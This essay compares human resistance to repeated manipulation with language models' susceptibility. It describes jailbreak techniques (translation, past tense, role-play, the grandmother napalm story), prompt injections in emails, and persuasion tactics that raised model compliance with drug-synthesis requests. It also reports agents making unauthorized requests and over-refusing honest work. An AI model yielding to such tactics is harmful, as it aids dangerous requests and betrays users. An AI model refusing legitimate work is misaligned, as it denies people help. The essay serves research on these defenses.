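# Human defenses against repeated manipulation and their substitutes in language models

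## What repeated manipulation is and what a model carries over

Manipulation is an attempt to get someone to believe or do something by misleading or pressuring them, where an honest account would probably have failed. Repeated manipulation is a series of such attempts on the same target by one party, who may learn from each failure. Psychologists have long studied how people resist it. Some users now also try it on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text by predicting which words come next. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, and these users repeatedly try to get them to comply anyway.

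A common example is a scammer who calls the same widow every Tuesday. In the first week he claims to be from her bank's fraud department and tells her to move her savings to a "safe" account. She hangs up. A week later he says he is a friend of her grandson, who has crashed a car and is too ashamed to call himself. Then he claims to be a tax official and gives her until noon to pay. He changes his story each time but always asks for money, and he keeps notes on how long she stayed on the line. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) lists habits of victims that scammers exploit, including social compliance, distraction, need and greed, and poor judgment when time is short. The tax official's call exploits at least two of these, social compliance and poor judgment under time pressure.

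Appeals to feeling or authority can be honest. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) sorts 42 persuasion strategies into 31 honest ones, such as citing a trustworthy authority, and 11 that coerce the target or distort the facts, such as impersonating an authority. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, points out that true statements can also mislead. For example, someone may give his real name and position and then overstate what the position entitles him to. Boots also counts attempts that fail, which matters here because those are the calls the caller learns from.

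The widow has three possible defenses. Her bank may have sent her a leaflet that describes the "safe account" story and explains what is wrong with it, a kind of preparation psychologists call inoculation. She may have lost money to such a caller before and distrusted unexpected calls ever since. Or she may hang up, think, and call the bank on the number on her card. The leaflet and the earlier loss help only if she still retains something from them when the phone rings, and it is doubtful whether a language model would retain anything similar.

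### What a model keeps and what it loses

A model's lasting memory is its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds. These do not change while people use the model. Anything else it can draw on must be in its context window, the text it can take into account when producing its next words. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Boots, for example, gave the small model in his experiments a window of 12,288 tokens.

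A session is one conversation, or one run of an agent (a model that acts through software tools), from an empty history to its end. Within a session, a chatbot seems to remember what the user said earlier because the surrounding software sends the model the transcript again at each turn. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants a conversation must send the earlier messages along with every new one. OpenAI's example is a knock-knock joke, whose third line makes no sense without the first two.

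A stateless model carries nothing from one session to the next, because its weights are fixed and the transcript of each session is not kept. The word describes how people run a model more than the model itself, since the same weights can serve a product with a memory feature and one without. Such a feature, called persistent memory, stores text or records that the software brings back into later sessions. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *New: Responses API feature*, describes a simple mechanism in which the software puts a conversation's stored items in front of the next input, then adds the new input and output to the store. The weights don't change, so the model can use only what was saved from earlier sessions.

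Memory within a session and memory across sessions are physically much the same, since both are text in the context window. They differ in who decides whether that text is there. A user who has just been refused can open a new chat, where the model has no record of the refusal but the user still remembers it in detail. Developers can remedy this more slowly by collecting the attacks they know of, training the model further, and releasing new weights, which then apply in every session.

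A model that can see the history can still be manipulated. In one of Boots's experiments, an AI agent agreed to help prepare a briefing. Another agent later asked for the briefing to be released to outsiders, which the user had not approved. When the earlier agreement was only present in the history, the first agent requested the release in 26 of 60 trials. When the other agent also cited the agreement as a reason to go ahead, the first agent requested it in 58 of 60. The permissions and the proposed action were the same in both conditions. The model was small (Qwen3-4B), and two fictional tasks are not much to generalize from, but the result is a reason not to assume that any memory protects a model, since a manipulator can use the record too.

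### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. According to The Spokesman-Review, a few English sentences are typically enough. Safety training shows the model many harmful requests paired with refusals. The user then looks for a form of the request that resembles none of them, such as a translation into Zulu, a question in the past tense, computer code containing the request, a role for the model to play, or a long conversation that escalates in small steps.

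In a prompt injection, the manipulator is usually a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email, and one message tells the assistant to forward the rest to a stranger. Some injections are commands, some are confidence tricks, and some are both. Boots gives the example of a report that falsely claims the user has already approved an action and tells the recipient to proceed.

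Either kind of attack can be part of repeated manipulation. A user who tries a jailbreak can start a new chat and try again, and whoever sent the email can send another next week.

### Discrimination and response bias

Suppose a target refuses more manipulative requests after some preparation than it did before. It may have become better at telling manipulative requests from honest ones, which is an improvement in discrimination, or it may distrust all requests more, which is a change in response bias. Telling which happened requires counting the honest requests it refused as well as the manipulative ones. The figures below are invented and assume 100 requests of each kind.

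| Target | Manipulative requests refused | Honest requests refused | Right decisions out of 200 | Discrimination (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any defense | 60 | 10 | 150 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| More distrustful | 80 | 24 | 156 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Better at telling them apart | 80 | 3 | 177 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | none | extreme |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, the standard way in psychology of pulling these two things apart. Let H be the share of manipulative requests that the target refuses and F the share of honest ones. Then

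d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means a readier refusal, whatever the request. The distrustful target and the discerning one both stop 80 manipulations, and a test that contained only attacks would score them as equals.

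When honest and manipulative requests are equally common, the target makes slightly more right decisions after becoming distrustful, 156 instead of 150. Most real requests are honest, though. If only 10 in 1,000 are manipulative, the distrustful target stops two more of them than it did before and turns away about 139 more honest people.

This problem occurs in practice. In another condition of the same experiment, Boots had the agent acknowledge the other agent's message without agreeing to it. The agent made unauthorized requests in only 4 of 60 trials, which could be mistaken for resistance, but it did the work in none of the 60 and passed unsupported claims as verified in 38. Boots therefore included honest cases in his later comparison of defenses, in which the user had approved the release and wanted it, so that an agent that refused everything would fail. When the agent was shown where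 each claim in a report came from, it still committed violations in 76 percent of attacks. Adding checks on the evidence and on the user's permissions reduced that to 15 percent, and the loss on honest tasks stayed within the five percentage points that Boots had set in advance as tolerable. This result is much closer to the third row of the table than to the second.

### Persuasion tactics that work on people also move models

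Comparing people's defenses with a model's makes little sense unless some of the same tactics work on both. The largest experiment on this question suggests that they do. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study, on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every prompt asked for help synthesizing one of six regulated drugs or chemicals. For each principle, the team wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

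Compliance rose from 35.3 percent with the control prompts to 51.3 percent with the persuasive ones. The table gives the rates for each principle, with an example of what the persuasive prompt changed.

| Principle | Example of the change | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Marie Curie asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model first answers a milder request | 47% | 83% |
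| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has copied out notes for it by hand | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | The system is about to reboot | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Students commonly look for different methods | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | "Your sister" asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Some individual cases showed much larger rises than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about one steroid 6 percent of the time when it came from an unknown woman and 66 percent of the time when it came from "your sister". The same article reports that persuasion more than doubled the overall odds of compliance, which is a slight overstatement because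 the pooled odds rose from 0.55 to 1.05, a factor of about 1.9.

Meincke and colleagues picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, because a change is easiest to see there, so the percentages don't estimate how often these models help with drug synthesis in general. They also counted partial answers as compliance. Another language model did the scoring, and its agreement with two human raters was good but not perfect (a correlation of about 0.73). The figures also don't rank the principles, because the results depended heavily on how the team worded each one. Boots's results agree with these only in part. His commitment appeal had a strong effect, while a claim of authority made no difference. But in his authority tests the violation rate was either zero or 100 percent before anyone claimed authority, so there was no room for an effect to appear.

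In an earlier round with an older model, GPT-4o mini, the same principles had raised compliance from 33.4 to 72.1 percent. That round used easier requests, such as asking the model to insult the user, so its rise is not strictly comparable to the smaller one in the newer models. The difference may not be due to the reasoning that the newer models write out before replying.

In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), two of the researchers, Meincke and Shapiro, say that when newer models detect a tactic, they resist it and compliance drops sharply. The team responded by hiding the tactic better, putting the time to the next reboot in a long list of dull technical details, where it did not look like pressure. This was a small case of repeated manipulation, because the experimenters learned from each failure while every new conversation began without any trace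 of the last.

### Shallow values or missing memory

People disagree about what the success of such simple tricks shows about a model. The online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* considers only flagrant requests, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. It argues that a model trained on most of the internet has ample evidence that people condemn such help, that no trainer ever rewarded it for giving any, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to stop it. Yet translating the request or changing its tense has been enough to get the recipe, and new tricks have turned up after each repair. The essay concludes that the model's values are shallow, in the sense that training instilled narrow habits of refusing familiar wording rather than the plain rule against helping people do serious harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published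 by the research organization FAR.AI, lends this some support. The speaker reports real progress against jailbreaks but attributes it to effort and investment, not to models simply getting smarter.

One reader of the essay objected that a model can be fooled without being bad. In a well-known jailbreak, the user says that his late grandmother used to sing him to sleep with a recipe for napalm, and asks to hear it again. If the story were true, he would already know the recipe, and repeating it would do no further harm. On this view, the model's moral judgment is passable, and the problem is that it believes false stories too easily. Another reader doubted that most jailbreaks work this way, since a string of gibberish doesn't deceive anyone. Neither reader had counted how many jailbreaks rely on deception.

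The reply about memory is that people would look just as weak as models if they forgot every previous attempt. In an early version of this argument, *Jailbreaking Humans vs Jailbreaking LLMs*, Thacker (2023) argued that people recognize these tricks because they have a lifetime of context, while a model has only the text it is given. He predicted that a near-infinite context window would end jailbreaks, but partly withdrew the prediction because people with all their memories still get scammed every day.

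The memory reply seems to explain some tricks better than others. Experience of liars helps people resist the grandmother story, but it hardly seems necessary for refusing to give a nerve-agent recipe in Zulu. However, the essay lists only the tricks that worked, not the failed attempts that came before them. The reader who defended the model's judgment also remarked that a carefully tuned jailbreak works much less well when paraphrased, which suggests that much of its success comes from trying different wordings until one works. Few people ever face so many attempts, and those who do can remember the earlier ones. If missing memory is the main problem, a model with a record of past attempts should refuse the next variation and still answer honest requests. If the model's values are shallow, some new wording should still succeed despite the record.

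## Inoculation: how people are warned and prepared

The idea behind the bank's leaflet comes from inoculation theory, which the social psychologist William McGuire modeled on vaccination in 1961. A vaccine uses a virus too weak to cause illness to prepare the body to fight the real one. McGuire proposed that a weakened version of a misleading argument, shown with a refutation, would likewise help people resist the full-strength version later. Misinformation researchers often call this prebunking because the refutation comes before the false claim.

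### The procedure

The procedure starts with a threat, which in this literature means the realization that something one believes, or takes to be safe, is open to attack. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, explain that an explicit warning can bring this about, but so can an unexpected argument against something a person has never doubted. The threat motivates people to prepare, since people who see no danger have no reason to. Participants then see a weakened example, which is a short or feeble version of the manipulation, and a refutation that explains why it fails. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a climate study that followed this order. The researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about the climate, then gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation before they saw it in full. In some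 versions, people also practice by writing their own refutations or looking for the trick in new examples.

The bank's leaflet might begin with a warning that criminals phone people and pretend to be bank staff. It would quote a line or two of such a call ("your account is under attack and we have to move your money tonight"), then explain that a bank can freeze an account itself and doesn't need the customer to move anything. The back might have three short phone conversations, with a question about which of them are fraudulent.

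A warning without the refuted example, which psychologists call forewarning, has a mixed record. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) cites an earlier synthesis of 12 studies in which people who got a warning were harder to persuade, but also reviewers who concluded that telling people a message's topic and position can make them more or less resistant. In an experiment by Clayton and colleagues, cited in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023), a general warning about misleading posts lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

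An inoculation can refute a single claim, such as the claim that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming, or it can teach people to recognize a technique used in many claims, such as quoting fake experts. Learning to recognize a technique should also help people resist stories that nobody has thought of yet, and there is some evidence that it does. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* (Lewandowsky and Yesilada, 2021) describes an experiment in which people learned about fake experts from the tobacco industry's old campaigns and then resisted the same trick in claims about the climate.

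In one experiment, 591 people in the United Kingdom watched either a five-minute animation about three misleading techniques (hasty generalization, appeals to emotion and polarization) or a video about bitcoin. The animation never mentioned Islam. Everyone then watched an anti-Muslim or a radical-Islamist video. Those who had seen the animation rated either video as less reliable and agreed with it less than the bitcoin group did. All the test videos were misleading, so the experiment doesn't show whether viewers of the animation would still have trusted an honest one.

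Designers also have to choose between reading and practice. In the first experiments, some participants read refutations and others wrote them, with similar results, and later researchers mostly had people read. Designers have since returned to practice with online games such as Bad News, in which players spread invented stories on a simulated social network and learn six common manipulation techniques by using them. Short videos are easier to distribute than games, and one series has run as advertising to more than 5 million YouTube users in the United States.

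### The first experiments

McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) studied cultural truisms, their term for beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that it is good to brush one's teeth often. People hold these beliefs firmly but have never had to defend them, so they have neither the motive nor the arguments to do so. For some truisms, participants worked through a few counterarguments and their refutations. For others, they got only arguments in favor (a "supportive defense") or nothing at all. A few days later, they read a strong attack on each belief. The beliefs whose counterarguments had been refuted weakened the least.

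The original article gave too few statistics to tell how large the effect was, and no direct replication appeared for sixty years. Fransen and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 679 students from three Dutch universities. They used two truisms, about the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education, and gave each student only one kind of treatment. Two to seven days later, the students read the attack, an essay of 750 to 800 words. Inoculation again protected beliefs better than supportive arguments or no preparation. The team had dropped 188 students who did not hold the truisms firmly enough after the first session, so the result applies to people who are already confident of the right answer.

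Another of McGuire's experiments is more relevant to a manipulator who changes his story. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961), 168 students read 600-word messages defending or attacking four health truisms, on the pretext of testing their analytic thinking. The attack used either counterarguments the student had just seen refuted or new ones. The table gives the average belief after the attack, on a scale where 15 means full agreement. Beliefs that were neither defended nor attacked averaged 12.44.

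| Preparation | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive arguments only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Refutation and supportive arguments | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation alone protected a belief almost completely against the arguments it covered, but gave no protection against new ones. When students also read supportive arguments, a new attack weakened their belief about half as much as it otherwise would have. McGuire's explanation is that a refutation alarms people, who then pay attention to supporting arguments they would otherwise have skipped as obvious. Other experiments at the time found that refutation alone gave some protection against new arguments, though less than against the refuted ones. A leaflet that only refutes the "safe account" story may therefore leave the widow little better prepared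 for the call about her grandson.

Confidence was a poor sign of resistance. Before any attack, supportive arguments alone strengthened belief more than any other preparation, raising it to 13.48. After the attack, those beliefs were nearly as weak as beliefs that had no preparation.

### How long the protection lasts

McGuire's students faced the attack within the same two-hour session, but a scammer may call weeks after the leaflet arrives. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 people to find out how fast the protection fades. They tested people immediately, after about 10 days and after about 30. Some participants also got a second lesson, called a booster, around the tenth day.

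In the text experiment, some participants read a message that described the scientific consensus on global warming and prepared them for misinformation about it. Immediately or days later, participants saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and estimated expert agreement as a percentage. Without preparation, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84 to 80 percent. Among people who had just read the message, the average rose from 85 to 92 percent.

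The table shows effect sizes (d), the differences between prepared and unprepared people in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.74 means that the average prepared person did better than about 77 percent of unprepared people, and d = 0.28 means better than about 61 percent.

| Lesson | At once | 8 or 9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a booster |
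|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video about one technique | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lesson still had some effect after a month, although a second statistical analysis gave only weak support for it by then. The booster seems to have helped, but less clearly than the table suggests. People who got a booster clearly differed from people who had no lesson, but their lead over people who had a single lesson was only 0.19, which was not significant.

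The game had the largest effect at first, but most of that effect faded within nine days. Players who got a second version of the game as a booster remembered its content better at 29 days but were not significantly more resistant. The experiment had only 674 participants, and the paper calls its results at 29 days inconclusive.

The paper contradicts itself about how long the video's effect lasts. According to the abstract, videos can work for a month, which fits the figure of 0.23, but in the discussion their effect lost significance within two weeks without a booster. Testing may explain the difference. In the experiment with the month-long effect, participants answered questions right after the first video, and Maertens and colleagues count such a quiz as a kind of booster.

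These figures don't show that text is better than a game, because the text dealt with a single claim and was tested on that claim, whereas the game taught six techniques and was tested on other material. Maertens and colleagues mention an earlier study by Basol and colleagues in which both formats taught techniques and the effect of the text wore off faster.

### Memory and motivation

Classical inoculation theory holds that people resist largely because they feel threatened and want to defend themselves, so protection should fade as that motivation fades. Maertens and colleagues suspected instead that protection fades because people forget the lesson. They measured memory with a multiple-choice test on the lesson's content, and motivation by asking people how much they wanted to protect themselves against misinformation.

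In all three formats, people who remembered more of the lesson also resisted manipulation better. Motivation was a weaker predictor. In the game experiment it had no significant effect of its own, though more motivated players remembered more. The booster results were also consistent with memory mattering more than motivation, since a second text or game improved memory but did not change motivation.

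The last video experiment tried to distinguish between the two explanations by using different boosters. One reminded people of the danger of misinformation without explaining again how manipulative language works, and another repeated the explanation without mentioning the danger. At 29 days the effect was 0.44 with the repeated explanation and 0.26 with the reminder of danger, which was hardly more than the 0.23 with no booster.

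The timing of the decline also looks like forgetting. The text lesson lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. Some older accounts predicted that protection would grow for a few days as people absorbed the lesson, but Maertens and colleagues found no sign of that.

Maertens and colleagues conclude that how long the lesson works depends mainly on how well people remember it, and that motivation helps chiefly by making them learn it better. The evidence that memory matters is good, but the evidence that motivation matters less is weaker. The reminder of danger did not make people more motivated, so the experiment could not test what more motivation would have done. They concede that a reminder that taught people nothing may have had little chance of working.

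One result doesn't fit the memory account very well either. Showing people the whole video again improved their memory at least as much as reminding them of the technique did, yet its effect on resistance was only 0.25. People who do well on a memory test may also just be more attentive, which would help them notice manipulation with or without the lesson.

If forgetting is the main problem, the obvious remedy is to repeat the lesson. Maertens and colleagues tested only one booster, but they expect that several would slow the forgetting, as repeated study does with other material.

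### Better judgment or more distrust

A meta-analysis by Banas and Rains (2010) found that inoculation has a positive effect on average. Fransen and colleagues add that various studies have found no effect or a negative one, and that only about half of the studies in the meta-analysis compared inoculation with supportive arguments. The meta-analysis includes none of McGuire's experiments because he reported too few statistics.

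*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 later studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculated people found misinformation less credible (d = −0.36), but the results varied widely between studies. Lessons about specific claims did better on some measures than lessons about techniques, and passive lessons did better than active ones. However, Lu and colleagues classed videos as active because viewers are likely to think up responses, so their comparison provides little evidence about the effect of practice itself.

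People may rate misinformation as less credible because they have become better at telling it from accurate information, or only because of a response bias toward calling everything false. The game's large initial effect in the experiments of Maertens and colleagues could have either cause, because it comes from ratings of misleading posts alone.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham raised the objection by reanalyzing data from five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. Participants had rated headlines on a scale. Any point on the scale can serve as the cut-off between "true" and "false", and each cut-off gives one rate of accepting true headlines and one of accepting false ones. Plotting these pairs of rates produces a receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false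 one, so it stays the same if someone becomes more suspicious and lowers every rating by a point. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games had made players readier to call any headline false without improving their ability to tell the two apart.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Stafford describes a second critical study, by Hoes and colleagues (2024), which collected its own data and also found more skepticism without better discrimination between true and false information. A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached a similar conclusion from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no more accurate, while paying them for right answers improved their accuracy. The preprint is weaker evidence on inoculation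 than its total suggests, because few participants were inoculated. Its supplement lists 729 in the main analysis and 2,711 in an extended one, plus another 1,466 who got inoculation combined with feedback.

Lu and colleagues' results are partial evidence against the objection that inoculation only breeds distrust. If it did, true information should have lost credibility too, but in their analysis it gained some (d = 0.20). The difference between people's ratings of true and false information also grew by 0.20, although only 12 of the 42 studies reported it.

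Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) replied more directly in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, applying the critics' kind of analysis to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved discrimination without making participants more distrustful overall. After reading this, Stafford moved back toward thinking that inoculation works, but he notes that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't remove it.

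*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a trial that also checked for such a bias. People who had learned to look for accuracy were very slightly better at recognizing false statements that argued for delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11), and their judgments of true statements stayed much the same. The analysis was exploratory, but this pattern doesn't look like general distrust.

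In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (October 2026) tested briefings on persuasion strategies drawn from fact-checked claims rather than chosen by researchers in advance. They sorted the strategies in 214,646 claims, from 51 languages, into 13 groups, then assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions, one of which had no briefing. The full briefing explained the strategies, let people practice on three claims with feedback, and reminded them that using a persuasive strategy does not make a claim false. Participants then rated the believability of 7 true and 13 false claims on a scale from 1 to 7.

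The full briefing widened the average gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.80) on topics that people said they knew little about, and hardly changed on familiar topics. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to language models and found larger gains.

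This is fairly good evidence that such a lesson need not spread distrust among people, and weaker evidence that it improves their judgment. Each group had only about 150 people, so a modest average benefit could easily have gone undetected. Participants rated their familiarity with each topic only after the briefing, which may have influenced their ratings. Only 85 percent of people finished the briefings about strategies, compared with 92 percent for the other briefings, so those who remained may have been more motivated.

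Much of the disagreement probably comes from the true items that each study uses. Someone who has learned to distrust lurid language will seem discerning if the false headlines are lurid and the true ones are dull, but merely distrustful if the true ones are just as alarming. In the video experiments of Maertens and colleagues, participants distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones, which is easier than distinguishing a manipulative appeal from an honest and urgent one. The widow has the harder task, because her bank's real fraud department may also phone her and sound worried.

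This is a good reason to include the reminder that Guo and colleagues added to their briefing. They cite supporting evidence from a 2024 trial by Pennycook and colleagues, in which a lesson about emotional manipulation improved people's judgment only when it came with a prompt to think about accuracy. Taken together, the studies make it likely that learning about a technique slightly improves people's ability to tell true items from false ones when the false items clearly use that technique. There is still little evidence that this improvement holds up when honest messages use the same techniques.

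### Headlines and live manipulators

In most of these trials, people rate headlines, posts or claims, or state a belief. Lewandowsky and Yesilada went a little further and had participants pick their next video from an imitation YouTube sidebar. In 35 of the 42 studies that Lu and colleagues pooled, researchers measured the effect immediately after the lesson.

A person who rates headlines in a study knows that the task is to judge them and can take time over it. The widow is on the phone with a man who answers her doubts as she raises them. If she mentions the leaflet, he can praise her for reading it and say that this is exactly the fraud he is calling about. He can also wait. If her memory of the leaflet fades as fast as memory of the climate text did, half its effect will be gone in a little over a week. Mock phishing emails, which employers send to see who clicks, are closer to her situation,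 but people learn from them by being fooled first.

None of the trials above includes a manipulator who sees what failed and tries something else. McGuire's attacks with new arguments come closest, and refutation alone gave no protection against them. Guo and colleagues did give an attacker their playbook, by having a language model write 2,000 false claims, some with the playbook and some without. Simulated readers rated the claims written with it as more believable on average. The team didn't use human readers because they thought it wrong to show people so much deliberately persuasive falsehood.

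## What people learn from being fooled

Being deceived changes people, but what they learn may be too narrow to protect them, such as distrust of one man's promises, or far too broad, such as distrust of anyone with something to sell. Some do become more cautious, like a widow who lost money to a caller and has distrusted unexpected calls ever since. Employers who send mock phishing emails rely on this effect, expecting that someone who has just fallen for a trick will be harder to trick again. But criminals buy and sell lists of people who have already paid a scammer, because those people are good prospects.

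### Two broken promises

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, came close to reproducing repeated manipulation in a laboratory. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played a game for money with what they believed was the same partner in every round. Each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Participants learned of his decision even if they had kept their money, so everyone had the same evidence about him.

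The partner also lied to half of the participants. Before the first round he promised to return $12, and before the second he wrote that this time he really would. The other half got no message in those rounds. The table compares deceived and undeceived participants who received no later messages from him.

| Round | What the partner returned | Difference the lies made to the share who passed |
|---|---|---|
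| 2 | $0 | +35 points |
| 3 | $9 | 0 |
| 4 | $9 | −15 points (not significant) |
| 5 | $9 | −30 points |
| 6 | $9 | −36 points |
| Long run (estimated) | $9 | −37 points |

By the second round, the deceived participants had seen the partner break a promise. A nearly identical promise from the same man still made them much more willing to hand over their money than people who had heard nothing from him. The first lie may have made the second promise somewhat less effective, but the experiment can't show by how much because no group received the second promise without the first.

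Participants were harder to win over after the partner's second lie. Before round 3, he promised some participants that he would return $9 every time. This raised passing by 58 points among people he had never lied to, but by only about 7 points among those he had lied to. An apology without a promise made no significant difference in either group.

Among participants who got no new promise, the lies made no difference in round 3, since two rounds of getting nothing back had made everyone wary. But as the partner kept returning $9, people he had merely shortchanged came to trust him again, while many of those he had lied to did not. The estimated earnings imply that about 89 percent of the undeceived would pass in the long run, against 52 percent of the deceived. It was reasonable to be cautious about a proven liar, but this caution would reduce the deceived participants' earnings to an estimated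 $7.57 a round, compared with $8.68 for the others.

The partner's earnings are less reassuring, because a scammer who disappears after round 2 would still gain by lying. Averaged over all the groups, a lying partner would have made $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, against $8.53 for one who took the money without promising anything. In the next four rounds, the liar would have made $3.95 a round, against $6.48. Over all six rounds, the liar would have made about $40 in total, against $43.

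The setting was also unusually good for learning, because participants discovered each lie within minutes and beyond doubt, while a real victim may not discover a fraud for months. Schweitzer and colleagues noticed that participants who passed readily in the early rounds, and so lost the most, were more willing to pass later too. They do not attribute this to the losses, because a trusting person would pass readily at both stages. Even so, the people betrayed most can be the most willing to risk it again.

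### When children stop believing a liar

Young children can need far more than two lies to learn to distrust someone. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010), Jaswal, Croft and colleagues had an adult repeatedly tell three-year-olds that a sticker was in one place when it was in another. The children kept looking where she said. With other three-year-olds, the adult silently marked the wrong place with an arrow, and these children soon learned to look elsewhere. Three-year-olds could evidently learn that a signal was unreliable, but they had trouble disbelieving a person who told them something.

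Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011), in *The Development of Distrust*, let children watch one adult give helpful advice and another give misleading advice. The three-year-olds then took advice from either adult, while the five-year-olds preferred the helper. The older children seem to have understood that someone may intend to mislead, which lets them learn from a trick played on somebody else. This is more useful than learning that "the sticker is never where she says", because it still applies when the same adult hides something different.

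### Showing people that a trick worked on them

The best evidence that falling for a trick can improve judgment comes from research on advertising. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to ask whether an expert in an ad was a real authority or an actor, and whether his expertise covered the product. Afterward, ads with fake experts persuaded the students less and ads with real experts persuaded them more. In a second experiment, the effect carried over to new ads and lasted for some time outside the laboratory.

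The third experiment added the experience of being wrong. Students first judged an ad that used a fake expert. The researchers then had them look back at their answers and told those who had found the ad at all convincing that it had fooled them. These students later resisted such ads better than students who had only read that everyone, themselves included, is vulnerable. People tend to think that advertising works on others but not on them, and this belief is easier to keep after a general warning than after seeing their own mistaken answer.

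However, the students got an explanation along with the embarrassment, so the experiment doesn't show that being fooled is enough on its own. A real scammer doesn't explain his method afterward, so the victim has to work out which part of the story should have warned her, and she may settle on the wrong part, such as the caller's accent.

Even a correct explanation can narrow what people look for. When undergraduates learned to check endorsers in this way, they recognized the fake expert but became more likely to miss the same ad's footnote restricting the offer. According to goal theory, a branch of motivation research, people pursuing one specific aim, such as catching fake experts, suppress competing aims at the same level. A broader lesson in viewing advertising critically helped students catch both tricks. The broader lesson is probably better preparation for manipulators who change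 their methods, since they benefit from narrow vigilance.

It is much less clear what people learn from everyday exposure without a teacher. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 918 judgments from 154 people about news fragments, some written by people and some by language models. Those who were more familiar with fake news tended to be better at judging whether a fragment was legitimate (a correlation of 0.29) and who or what had written it (0.35). The correlation for legitimacy accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation between people. Being well informed might explain both the familiarity and the better judgment, and Loth and colleagues accept that only an experiment could settle whether one causes the other.

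They also report that participants seemed to get better at detecting machine-written text early in a session. Their evidence is that average ratings moved toward "human-written", but that shift could just as well be a change in response bias.

### How distrust spreads to honest parties

The same line of research gives reason to worry that people who are not taught to discriminate learn to distrust too broadly. Darke and Ritchie (2007) cite complaints to a Canadian regulator about advertisements that offered cheap printers without saying they were refurbished, or described a basic car model as well equipped. They ran a series of experiments on how people respond to later advertisements after one has deceived them. Participants became more negative about both the advertiser who had misled them and other advertisers. The distrust extended to other regions, kinds of products and types of claims,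 and it also hurt firms with better products.

Darke and Ritchie explain this as defensive stereotyping. The deceived person falls back on a low opinion of advertising in general and judges the next ad by that, rather than concluding that one firm lied. Ray (2007) reports in *Suspicious minds*, published by the university where Darke taught, that the effect was still present for ads that participants saw 24 hours later. Distrust can also spread without a lie. In *Great expectations and broken promises*, Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010) found that it extended to unrelated companies after a product fell short of buyers' expectations.

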